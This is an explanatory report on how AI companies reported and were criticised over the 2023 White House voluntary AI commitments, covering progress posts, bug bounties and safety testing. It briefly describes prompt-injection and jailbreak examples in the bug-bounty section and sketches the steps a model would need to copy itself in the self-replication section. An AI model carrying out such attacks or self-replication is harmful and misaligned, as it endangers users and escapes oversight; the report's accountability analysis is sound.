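All three commitments marked "More work is needed" require a company to disclose information or help outsiders look for flaws. They cover sharing information with rivals and governments, rewarding people who find weaknesses, and reporting to the public. Hickok's reservation about red-teaming also concerned outside access. The magazine judged that the companies did best where they could hire researchers, fund projects and build products as they chose.

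## What did the companies publish about their own progress?

MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done. Amazon, Google and Salesforce also published their own progress posts unprompted. No signatory was required to publish one, so the companies could choose what to count as progress and which promises to discuss.

Google published the first account, within months of the July 2023 signing. Amazon published two posts in July 2024, and Salesforce followed on 23 September 2024, a year after it signed. Microsoft's transparency report of May 2024 covers similar topics but fulfilled a separate pledge.

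It is unclear whether Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Meta, OpenAI or the remaining signatories published anything equivalent. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had at least replied to MIT Technology Review. Outsiders were still asking for such accounts at the end of 2024. The Brennan Center (2025), a US policy institute, published emails that include a December request to Amazon for a statement on the commitments.

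### Amazon's update in New York

Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced its update on 10 July 2024 at its annual summit in New York, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024). Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice president for generative AI, wrote the update, Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI*. He does not name the White House, but his headings follow the commitments. One heading, on collaboration "among companies and governments regarding trust and safety risks", repeats most of the wording of commitment 2.

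Philomin covered testing and safety tools, watermarks, collaboration, and the use of AI for public problems. He did not mention protecting model weights or rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which are commitments 3 and 4 and the only two that the White House listed under security. Amazon told MIT Technology Review that same month about its web form for security researchers, so the omission is weak evidence of inaction on commitment 4. Readers of the update learn nothing about the protection of model weights, which is the promise they are least able to check for themselves.

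The passage on testing mostly concerns Titan, Amazon's own family of models. Amazon had human testers probe the models for flaws, had people rate the models' answers, and ran automated benchmarks. It also built its own sets of difficult prompts to track the progress of Titan Text, the language model, during development. Philomin explained that Amazon used a variety of tests because a single set of prompts is unlikely to give a full picture of how a model performs. Titan Text went through several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness.

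This is a reasonable description of a testing process, but it covers only part of commitment 1. The commitment requires independent experts as well as staff, and Philomin did not say whether any testers came from outside Amazon. He gave no results and did not mention biological or chemical risks or a model's capacity to copy itself.

It is also unclear whether the commitments covered the models Philomin described. When Amazon signed, it said the promises concerned future models "overall more powerful than any currently released foundation models". Philomin did not claim that Titan Text Premier, the newest model he discussed, met that description. If it did not, the commitments did not require Amazon to red-team it or publish a report on it, and Amazon deserves some credit for doing both. But the update would then contain no example of Amazon testing a language model that commitment 1 covered.

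In the update, Amazon claimed that Guardrails, a tool AWS customers can use to add safety and privacy protections to their own applications, blocks up to 85% of harmful content on top of the protection already built into the models. If a model's own safeguards let 100 harmful items through, Guardrails would stop at most 85 of them. The claim would still be true if the tool stopped 85 in one test and 30 in most others. Philomin did not describe the test behind the number. The benefit also depends on customers choosing to use the tool and setting it up well.

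His entry on watermarks fits the White House text better. Besides the invisible watermark on Titan images, AWS had introduced a preview of a service that checks for it, and commitment 5 includes both. The checking service was part of Bedrock, the AWS platform for building generative AI applications, so it was more useful to developers than to someone who sees a suspicious picture on social media. Philomin said the watermark was designed to resist tampering, but gave no figure for how often it survives cropping or compression.

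Amazon had also created more than ten AI Service Cards, its version of model cards, including one in May 2024 for Titan Text Premier. The cards describe a model's intended uses and limitations, how Amazon designed it, and how customers can get the best performance from it. This covers much of what commitment 6 requires, but Philomin's description does not mention the results of adversarial testing, which companies are also supposed to publish.

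On collaboration, Philomin cited memberships that Amazon had also mentioned to MIT Technology Review, along with a contribution of $5 million in computing credits to the US AI Safety Institute, which could use them to develop ways of evaluating the safety of large models. The credits are more concrete than a membership and may have led to better tests, but donating them is different from telling a rival or a government about a dangerous capability, which is the subject of commitment 2.

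Amazon's update cites its customers' work as examples of using AI to address public problems. BrainBox AI had built a virtual assistant on AWS that helps building managers save energy, and the drug company Gilead used AWS's generative AI to judge whether clinical studies were feasible. Amazon was also offering free courses as part of a plan to teach AI skills to 2 million people by 2025. The update doesn't say how many people had been trained so far.

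Some of these claims became stronger when the press repeated them. Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who covered the announcement for SiliconANGLE, interviewed two AWS employees and summarised the update. Philomin had described several rounds of red-teaming for Titan Text, but Kerravala wrote that each model undergoes repeated human testing. He also described the watermark as tamper-resistant, when Philomin had said it was "designed to be tamper-resistant". Kerravala welcomed the measures but thought companies should treat such initiatives as a minimum.

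### Amazon's part in the anniversary, and its second post

The day after the update, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, spoke at the Washington AI Network's anniversary event about AI's opportunities and challenges and about Amazon's work on secure AI for businesses. He also stressed the value of frameworks that connect industry, government and researchers, according to the Washington AI Network. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, joined the State Department's Seth Center on the panel that followed.

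Zapolsky was the only speaker from a signatory. The network also lists Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, among those present, but doesn't quote him. Scale AI's head of government relations was in the audience. On 20 July, Haddad (2024) released *Rep. Don Beyer, David Zapolsky, Dr. Seth Center, and Rebecca Finlay*, a podcast episode with the same four speakers.

Two days later Amazon published an essay by Zapolsky, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI* reported. Unlike Philomin, Zapolsky discussed the White House commitments by name. He wrote that fears about AI had been "understandable yet still largely abstract", and that government and industry had responded with a promising consensus. In his view, the year had brought significant progress on responsible deployment, transparency and information sharing.

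Zapolsky gave little evidence for this. He cited the invisible watermarks for deployment and the AI Service Cards for transparency. He described the work of the AI Safety Institute Consortium for information sharing, but gave no example of anything Amazon had shared. He did not discuss red-teaming, model weights or outside reporting of flaws. He spent much of the essay arguing that governments should agree on AI rules across borders, to protect American prosperity and security without holding back innovation.

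Amazon gave a count of more than 70 in both posts but described what it had counted differently. Philomin wrote that the company had developed "over 70 internal and external offerings, tools, and mechanisms" in support of responsible AI. Zapolsky wrote that Amazon had "launched more than 70 responsible AI capabilities and features". An internal mechanism might be a checklist that staff complete before a product is released, which most readers would not call a feature or expect a company to launch. The posts appeared twelve days apart and probably refer to the same list, but neither includes it, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 70 reached customers.

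The other large total, Amazon's claim of more than 500 research papers, studies and scientific blogs on responsible AI, has a similar weakness. It counts a blog post the same as a peer-reviewed paper and has no start date. Philomin said the company had "published or funded" the work, while Zapolsky's wording leaves out the funding.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied to Zapolsky's essay on 1 August in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). The group appreciated the watermarks and the service cards. It objected to Zapolsky's call for all companies to "commit" to responsible deployment, because he had not explained what that would involve. It also doubted that executives would put informal promises ahead of returns to shareholders. The group was happy for Amazon's experts to help design safety standards, but did not want any large company to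 be the "sole judge in its own case". It called for outside evaluations and for government to have the power to step in when a company failed them.

Amazon chose the topics, decided what counted as a tool and reported its own total. It could have done all this honestly and still left out whatever went badly. The same objection applies to progress posts in general.

### Salesforce's eight entries

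Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) has a numbered entry for each of the eight promises, in the White House's order. The company, which sells business software, presented the entries as highlights from a longer white paper. This format makes its account easier to check than Amazon's, because a reader can compare each heading with the text beneath it.

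Salesforce's entry on red-teaming is the strongest. Commitment 1 requires both internal and external testing, and Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones across its AI models. It said that, as a result, one marketing feature produced 35% fewer toxic, biased or unsafe outputs, and its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) gained extra protection against bias.

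Salesforce's 35% cut in unsafe outputs is unusual in a progress post because it describes a change in how a product behaved. Its importance depends on the original rate, which Salesforce did not give. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs had been unsafe, the cut would leave 13, but if 200 had been unsafe, it would leave 130, which is still a serious problem. Salesforce did not say how it measured the change or what happened in its other features. It also did not name the models that the two external exercises covered, so readers cannot tell whether outside experts tested every major release.

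For outside reporting, Salesforce cited an investment of more than $18.9 million in its bug bounty programme. The programme covers the company's technology in general, and Salesforce did not say in its post how much of the money went to people who found flaws in AI. The September 2023 text from the White House allows a company to add its AI systems to an existing bounty, so Salesforce may well have kept the promise. But the $18.9 million figure does not show whether researchers found any flaws in AI. A count of the AI flaws that outsiders reported and Salesforce fixed would have been more useful, even if it was small.

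Salesforce also said that users can report vulnerabilities through a feedback function in its Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards in its AI products. The company did not mention a reward for reports in the post.

#### Commitment 5: a question about images, an answer about reviews

Salesforce's fifth entry appears to answer a promise but does not. Its heading refers to mechanisms that let users understand whether "visual content is AI-generated", including through provenance or watermarks. Salesforce left out the word "audio", which is in the White House's heading. Under the heading, Salesforce reports that its Responsible AI and Technology Team had completed more than 350 ethics reviews in the past year. These reviews had produced over 100 "trust patterns", which are standard safeguards that Salesforce builds into its AI features.

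Watermarks and provenance records are meant to give people who see a picture later a way to check where it came from. Ethics reviews, which staff carry out on a product, don't do this, whether Salesforce completes 350 of them or 3,500.

One of the 100 patterns might be a label for AI-generated images, but Salesforce does not describe one in this entry. If none of its models in scope produced images or audio, saying so would have been a complete answer. The white paper may discuss provenance more directly, so the post is weak evidence that Salesforce had no such tool. The post is still misleading as a summary, because a reader who saw only the headings and figures would take commitment 5, with its two large numbers, for one of the company's better entries.

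#### The remaining entries

Several other entries nearly meet the promise. On model weights, Salesforce reported "rigorous measures" for operational, cyber and physical security. It mentioned secure storage for API keys (the codes that let one piece of software use another) and separate zones of trust within its systems. These measures could help protect weights, but Salesforce did not say who could access its unreleased weights or how it would notice an employee copying them, although its own heading refers to insider threats.

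Salesforce wrote that it publishes model cards for "a number of our predictive AI models". A predictive model estimates something, such as how likely a customer is to buy. Commitment 6, on public reporting, concerns generative models, so these cards cover the wrong kind of system. Salesforce also mentioned public documents on product risks, which may cover generative features.

For information sharing, Salesforce cited over 20 public articles from the past year and guides for customers, including a quick-start guide to NIST's risk framework. These offer general advice that could help a business new to AI, but commitment 2 is about warning others of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Salesforce did not name a forum it had joined to share such warnings.

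Salesforce's entry on societal research is a better match. It includes published work on measuring trust and safety in language models, and AuditNLG, a library of safety software that anyone can use. The last entry, on climate, begins with a plan to reduce the environmental impact of AI itself, which is worthwhile but addresses a problem that AI helps to cause. The closest match to commitment 8 is an accelerator programme that helps nonprofits develop AI tools for climate problems. Salesforce gave no figures for what those tools had achieved.

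### Google's early document and Microsoft's separate report

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* is undated, but its contents place it in 2023. It says the White House meeting took place "in July" and presents the DEF CON hacking conference of August 2023 as recent news. It also mentions Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but not Gemini, the model family that replaced it. The document therefore covers only the first few months, so it cannot show how Google handled its most important release of the year that followed.

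Google reproduced the text of all eight commitments and listed its work under them. The entries on red-teaming are detailed. Google took part in a public event at DEF CON where more than 2,000 people tested language models from several companies, and invited 30 expert bug hunters to examine its public products in more depth. Inside the company, hundreds of specialists held over 2,600 conversations with a model to look for safety problems. Google wrote that this had helped it make the technology safer, but gave no example of a flaw it had found and fixed. The bug hunters were testing released products, whereas commitment 1 is mainly about the release of new models.

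On outside reporting, Google had extended its bounty programme to flaws in its AI systems, which is exactly what commitment 4 calls for. The two sums in the same part of the document are much weaker evidence of progress. Google had paid security researchers over $12 million "last year", but that was 2022, before the commitments existed, and the payments covered flaws in all its products. The other sum, $20 million, is the prize money in a competition that Google had agreed to join, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competitors use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, so the prizes do not reward finding flaws in Google's AI.

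Other entries also mix close matches with loose ones. Google launched a trial version of its SynthID watermark, which directly addresses commitment 5. It listed this alongside a new rule requiring election advertisers to disclose digitally altered material. The rule may help voters, but it governs what advertisers submit, not what Google's models produce. Under information sharing, Google cited the Frontier Model Forum and a conference of state legislators where it had run a stand on Bard and safety.

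As its public reporting, Google cited an update on how it applies its AI principles and a paper on how it built its red team. The paper explains what red-teaming is, which attacks the team simulates and what Google learned. Other developers could learn from it, but it does not report a particular model's abilities and limits, which commitment 6 requires.

Google also claimed "significant progress toward living up to our commitments", without giving details, in *How we're partnering with the industry, governments and civil society*, an undated list that probably comes from 2024, since it includes the AI Safety Institute Consortium. A more useful item on the list is that Google had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to some of its most capable models for research and safety work. This bears on commitment 1 because the institute is an outside body with its own expertise, although Google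 did not say which models the institute had examined or whether it did so before their release.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the foreword to the company's first Responsible AI Transparency Report. They said Microsoft had promised in July 2023 to publish such a report every year, a step that "reached beyond" the White House commitments.

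According to the foreword, the report explains how Microsoft identifies, measures and manages the risks of generative AI, with case studies of particular releases, and how it helps customers who build their own applications. Some of this could be evidence for commitments 1 and 6. But Microsoft did not organise the report around the eight commitments, and an annual account of its methods does not replace the reports on each significant new model that commitment 6 requires. Microsoft could have kept this extra pledge in full and still missed part of commitment 6, or the reverse.

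### How the posts compare

The posts differ most in whether their entries address the commitment, give a number, show an effect, and separate new work from work that began before the company signed. In the table below, an entry addresses a commitment "directly" if it describes the main thing the company committed to in the White House text, and "in part" if it describes only some of that or a related activity. The Salesforce row covers the post without the white paper, and Microsoft is absent because its report was not a response to the commitments.

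| Post | Answers the commitment? | Gives a number? | Shows an effect? | Separates new work from old? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Directly: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8. In part: 3, 6 | For 1 and 4 | No | Rarely; the $12 million predates signing |
| Amazon, AWS update, 10 July 2024 | Directly: 2, 5, 6, 7, 8. In part: 1. Not at all: 3, 4 | For most topics, such as $5 million in credits | One claim, "up to 85%", for a customer tool | In part; it dates several launches, but the main totals run "to date" |
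| Amazon, Zapolsky's essay, 22 July 2024 | Directly: 5, 6. In part: 2, 7. Not at all: 1, 3, 4, 8 | Yes, mostly company-wide totals | No | No |
| Salesforce, 23 September 2024 | Directly: 1, 4, 7. In part: 2, 3, 6, 8. Not at all: 5 | For 1, 2, 4 and 5 | One, the 35% reduction in a marketing feature | In part; two entries cover "the last year" or "the past year" |

Google's document is the oldest, but it follows the commitments most closely. Its format probably helped, because printing each commitment in full obliges a company to respond to it and lets readers see when the response does not match. Amazon organised its update around its own themes, so only readers who already know the eight commitments will notice that two are missing.

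Whether an entry included numbers was a poor guide to its quality. Salesforce's entry on commitment 5 includes two figures but does not answer the question, while Google's entry on SynthID answers it without any. Most of the figures measure how much a company did or spent, such as the number of exercises, articles or reviews, or the dollars spent. They would be more informative with a total for comparison. Nineteen internal exercises is thorough for a company that released five models, but less so for one that released fifty.

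Only two figures in the four posts describe an effect. Salesforce's 35% is the better of the two because it compares a feature before and after the company acted on its tests, while Amazon's 85% is the best performance of a product it sells to others. Neither company published enough for an outsider to repeat the measurement.

A company could keep a commitment largely through work it had started before signing. If it already had a good bounty programme in 2022 and added its AI systems to it, it has kept commitment 4, but only the addition could be a result of the commitments, and even that might have happened anyway. Amazon had service cards and a way to report vulnerabilities by the time it signed, according to its July 2023 statement. Google opened its document by tracing its responsible AI work back to 2014. Both companies reasonably presented their long experience as a strength, but this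 makes it harder to find what was new.

Amazon's update is more informative about timing than its totals suggest. Philomin gave dates for the release of Guardrails, the Titan Text Premier card and the memberships, all between February and May 2024. He also wrote that employees had spent tens of thousands of hours in responsible AI training since July 2023, the month the commitments were signed. The dates show that these actions came after the signing, but not that the commitments caused them.

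All four posts are weakest on the protection of model weights. Amazon did not discuss it, and Salesforce described its general security. Google came closest to addressing it, but wrote that it was still developing internal standards and technical controls to keep its models confidential and intact. None of the three companies disclosed how many people could access an unreleased model's weights, or whether anyone had tried to steal them.

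## Where did critics find that practice fell short of the promises?

The progress posts and the replies to MIT Technology Review came from the companies. The AI newsletter Transformer published a harsher account, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The article relied mainly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch.

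Transformer's review is undated, but its contents place it in mid-July 2024 or shortly afterwards, at about the same time as Heikkilä's. The review calls a Washington Post report on OpenAI "recent", and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) covered the same revelations on 12 July.

Stein-Perlman told the newsletter that companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments, but also that most companies were technically meeting most of them, though often weakly. Both statements can be true. Some of his examples describe conduct that may break a promise, others describe promises kept with very little effort, and in a few cases outsiders couldn't see what a company had done. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC agreed that there was little follow-through.

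The author disclosed that their partner works at Google DeepMind. The author criticises Google only over its bug bounty, and accepts that the bounty technically complies. This light criticism may be fair, and other evidence supports several of the claims about Google's rivals. But the author faults Microsoft and Meta over tests for self-replication without saying whether Google runs such tests.

### Bug bounties that left out jailbreaks

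Commitment 4 gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of weaknesses outsiders should have an incentive to disclose, but the White House text does not list the flaws a bounty must reward.

OpenAI already had a bug bounty when it signed the commitments. The programme launched in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000 and did not cover problems with the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The terms on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme, still had this exclusion in late July 2024. Researchers could earn money for finding a way into someone else's ChatGPT account. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, were out of scope, as were other issues with the content of prompts and answers, unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service.

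Stein-Perlman counted this as a failure to meet the commitment, and he has good grounds in the text. Commitment 4 begins by recognising that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and much of the red-teaming in commitment 1 is meant to find dangerous or biased behaviour in models. A bounty that excludes such behaviour misses many of the flaws the promise appears to cover.

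OpenAI could reply that its existing bounty programme covered ChatGPT, which is an AI system, and so met the wording of the option to include AI systems in an existing programme. That reading would mean OpenAI had already met the commitment three months before making it, so signing required no change. Stein-Perlman's reading makes more sense of the commitment, but the wording is loose enough that it is arguable whether OpenAI breached it.

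Transformer reported that the bug bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and attempts to get a model to help with misuse, but the newsletter accepted that the programmes technically met the commitment. Stein-Perlman said the commitment's wording was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

| Company | What its bounty excluded | Evidence for the exclusion | Did it meet commitment 4? |
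|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model safety problems, including jailbreaks, without a separate security effect | The programme's own terms, July 2024 | Doubtful |
| Microsoft | Jailbreaks and help with misuse | Transformer; similar exclusions in later Microsoft terms | In letter |
| Google | Jailbreaks and help with misuse | Transformer | In letter |
| Meta | Jailbreaks and help with misuse | Transformer | In letter |

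Microsoft's programme shows how a company can keep this promise and gain little safety from it. In October 2023, three months after signing, Microsoft announced that security researchers could submit flaws in the AI-powered version of Bing (Miyashita, 2023). This was a new step of the kind the commitment calls for.

But the bounty's terms limited what it could achieve. By December 2024, Microsoft listed prompt injection attacks that affect only the attacker among the submissions that typically earn no reward. In prompt injection, an attacker writes input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, similarly excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on other users.

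Suppose one researcher finds that hidden text in a shared document can make an AI assistant send a colleague's emails to a stranger, and another finds a prompt that gets the same assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent. The first flaw could qualify for a reward because it harms another user. The second probably would not, because the only user it affects is the one who typed the prompt, and the people a nerve agent could kill are not users of the assistant. Yet commitment 1 lists chemical weapons in its first group of risks, and explaining how to make one is clearly an "unsafe behavior".

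The companies had a practical reason for these limits. OpenAI said in its terms that model safety problems are not individual bugs that staff can fix directly, and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. The form is useful, but the terms offered no reward for those reports, and commitment 4 is about giving outsiders an incentive. That July, Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that any bounty first needs a really clear definition of a bug. Jailbreaks fit such a definition badly because someone can often reword a blocked prompt, and a company might end up paying for dozens of versions of one weakness.

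This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a weaker reason to pay for none. The White House text also allows contests and prizes, which suit problems that have no single fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) later offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. The target was narrow, and judges could tell whether an entry had succeeded. OpenAI has since set up a public bounty for safety problems. The bounty still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular types of harm.

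MIT Technology Review marked commitment 4 down for a lack of audits. The exclusion of unsafe model behaviour from bounties is a more basic problem, because it means the magazine's count of five companies with AI bounties, including OpenAI, overstates how many were paying outsiders to find such behaviour.

### Tests for self-replication

Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. The White House text is unusually specific on this point, listing self-replication as one of five areas for red-teaming. Both companies signed in July 2023, so they could not rely on the "where relevant" qualifier in the September text.

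A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the newsletter that the company does not specifically test for self-replication, but said it does assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning what they can do in computer attacks without a person's help. Those capabilities could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

To copy itself, a model would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install the right software and start the copy. Hacking skills could help with the first two steps, because the model might steal the weights from its developer's servers or take over a stranger's machine. Meta's cyber tests would be reassuring if a model had to break into a secure system to get its weights and could not do so.

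Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A Llama model trying to copy itself would not have to steal them, and it could rent a computer if it had access to money. The remaining work is mostly routine system administration. The model could therefore do badly on a hacking test and still be able to set up a copy of itself, though a high score would be a good reason to investigate further. The White House text also lists cyber capabilities separately, so testing for them does not replace testing for self-replication.

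Meta's reply is good evidence that it skipped a specific test, but weaker evidence that it broke the commitment. Commitment 1 requires "significant attention" to self-replication but does not prescribe a test, so a company could perhaps comply by analysing a model's other abilities and concluding that replication was far out of reach. The commitment also covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and Transformer did not name any Meta or Microsoft model that should have been tested. If neither company had released a model that surpassed GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals, the commitment did not yet require either to examine self-replication.

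The case against Microsoft is weaker still, because Transformer wrote only that the company did "not appear" to run such tests and did not report any reply from Microsoft on the subject. Microsoft could have tested a model within scope without disclosing its procedure. That would have met the testing requirement in commitment 1, but not the requirement that companies disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

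The public record had improved only slightly by February 2025, when Microsoft and Meta published policies on how they would handle dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman found the policies vague. Microsoft promised robust evaluation but did not specify its tests, and he found Meta's evaluation plan unclear too. He gave Meta some credit for suggesting that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. That would be a useful safeguard for open models, but it depends on tests that can find those capabilities.

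### One week of testing for GPT-4o

Transformer's other main example came from a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, on OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks, which it defined as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

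The testers finished the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The employees objected to OpenAI treating the tests as an afterthought. They had expected the model to pass, and none of them claimed that the tests had found a serious danger.

OpenAI disputed that conclusion, but a member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and that the schedule had been "squeezed". He thought a week was long enough for the tests, but said the company was rethinking its approach because this was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. She said it had carried out extensive internal and external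 tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The preparedness team had also planned for a tight schedule. In April its representative agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These preparations make a rushed week less worrying, because the staff had already practised and a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch.

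But the fallback would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. That review had high stakes because OpenAI's own framework allows it to deploy only models that score "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. The White House text contains no such rule, so the tests mattered more under the framework than under commitment 1.

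Transformer's summary, that OpenAI rushed through "internal testing" in one week, is too broad if readers take it to cover all the safety work on the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. Their work supports Held's statement about external testing and fits the promise to use independent experts. It does not show that the week of catastrophic-risk tests was adequate, since the numbers of testers and languages are weak evidence of how deeply anyone examined a particular danger.

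The dates also show that some of the external testing took place after the launch. This may have been reasonable, because the red-teamers used the iPhone app in the final phase and OpenAI had kept back some features it was still examining. But the red-teamers tested snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, so it is unclear how much of their testing covered the version that the public received in May.

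One week of testing does not breach the numbered text, because Commitment 1 requires a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" programme of red-teaming for major releases but sets no minimum length. The document's introduction is stricter about timing, since it describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public". A hurried test can meet that duty if it is good enough. The Post's sources and OpenAI disagreed about whether this one was, and neither gave the newspaper results that would let an outsider decide.

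The system card might have helped, but OpenAI published it on 8 August, after the first anniversary of the commitments and nearly three months after GPT-4o launched in May and people began using it. Commitment 6 sets no deadline for such reports, so a company could argue that it had broken no promise as long as it published the information eventually. After readers raised this point about an earlier article, Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* conceded it, but still considered the spirit of the commitment clear, because the reports are supposed to help people understand the systems they use.

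Complaints continued after OpenAI promised to allow more time. In 2025, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, Stein-Perlman wrote that this matched earlier evidence of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and that OpenAI was breaking its commitments. He was less sure that critics should demand detailed tests before every launch, because a company might reduce misuse just as well, and more cheaply, by launching with a margin of safety and stricter filters while it finished slower tests. He did not think OpenAI was doing that either.

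## What did companies decline to answer?

A published review may lack a company's answer to a question about its commitments because the company refused to comment, sent a long reply that omitted the key fact, or never received the question. The gap looks the same in each case, but the reasons reflect very differently on the company.

### Refusals, incomplete answers and questions nobody asked

Of the seven companies that MIT Technology Review contacted in July 2024, only Inflection declined to comment. Mustafa Suleyman, its co-founder and its chief executive when it made the commitments, had left for Microsoft in March 2024. His departure may explain why Inflection declined, though this is a guess. Inflection had made the commitments in its own name, so they still applied after he left.

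Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained to Transformer that companies' answers were incomplete. Even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, he said, the public didn't know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. A company could truthfully say it tested a model for biological risks whether its staff typed in 20 textbook questions or virologists spent a month with the model, and whether the model gave dangerous help once or in half of the attempts.

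The White House text supports Fergusson on both points. Commitment 1 requires companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures, and commitment 6 requires them to report the results of adversarial testing. But he overstated the problem if he meant that companies published no results. In September 2024 Ben Buchanan again pointed to the reports that companies publish with major new systems, which he said show how each system performed in tests (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, MLex). The two men were partly talking about different documents. A model card usually contains some results, which the company selects, while a progress post or a reply to a journalist often contains none.

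MIT Technology Review did not question the eight companies that signed in September 2023, which made up more than half of the 15 signatories at the time. Its article therefore does not show whether Cohere red-teamed its models or how Stability AI marked its images.

A company's absence from a paragraph that mentions its rivals does not show that it declined to answer. In discussing tests by outside experts before launch, Miller mentions Anthropic and OpenAI, which worked with the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, but not Google. Google had published a statement that it gave the UK institute access to some of its most capable models. It may have left this out of its reply, or Miller may not have had room for it.

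### After the election

Two sets of reporters questioned the companies again in late 2024. After Donald Trump won the November election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they planned to stick to the commitments. A company could answer this in one word, without collecting evidence or revealing a secret.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment on whether they still stood by their commitments, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only three companies clearly said they did. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

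OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied without answering. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, and pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. Amazon promised to keep collaborating with policymakers, and Salesforce promised to keep creating guardrails. IBM argued against burdensome regulation, including mandatory third-party audits. FedScoop printed neither an answer nor a refusal from the other seven companies, including Google, Meta and Apple.

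Anthropic and Microsoft would not discuss their intentions, but this does not show that they had abandoned the commitments. Both gave details of their work to MLex for an article published on 27 November, as did all the other original signatories except Inflection. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, sent a general statement that the company was continuing its safety evaluations, red-teaming and research.

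The replies to MLex had the gap that Fergusson described. Anthropic said the UK institute had tested the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and had shared the results with its US counterpart. Two government bodies therefore had the findings, but Miller's article contains none of them. Miller also noticed that no company's update used the word "audit". This is weaker evidence of evasion, because the White House had not asked the companies for audits.

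### The Brennan Center's request

On 18 and 19 December 2024, Abdiaziz Ahmed, the Brennan Center's technology policy strategist, wrote to companies and asked them to state the specific actions they had taken, preferably under each numbered commitment. The center later published the correspondence, which opens with Ellen Schrantz's (2025) reply for Amazon.

Ahmed asked about both the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, which 27 companies signed in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists ten of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments.

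Six of those ten replied, and so did Palantir, which had signed only the White House commitments. The Brennan Center (2025) recorded "No submission" for Adobe, Anthropic, IBM and Meta. The published emails contain no exchange with Apple, Cohere, Nvidia, Salesforce or Scale AI, none of which had signed the accord. These five companies may have ignored a request or never received one.

| Company | MIT Technology Review, July 2024 | FedScoop, after the November 2024 election | Brennan Center, December 2024 to January 2025 |
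|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Gave details | General statement | General account, with nothing on model weights |
| Anthropic | Gave details | Declined to comment | No reply |
| Google | Gave details | No answer in the article | Answered on all eight commitments |
| Inflection | Declined to comment | Stood by the commitments | Answered on all eight, and admitted gaps |
| Meta | Gave details | No answer in the article | No reply |
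| Microsoft | Gave details | Declined to comment | Answered on the election accord only |
| OpenAI | Gave details | General statement | Answered on all eight |
| Adobe | Not asked | No answer in the article | No reply |
| IBM | Not asked | General statement | No reply |
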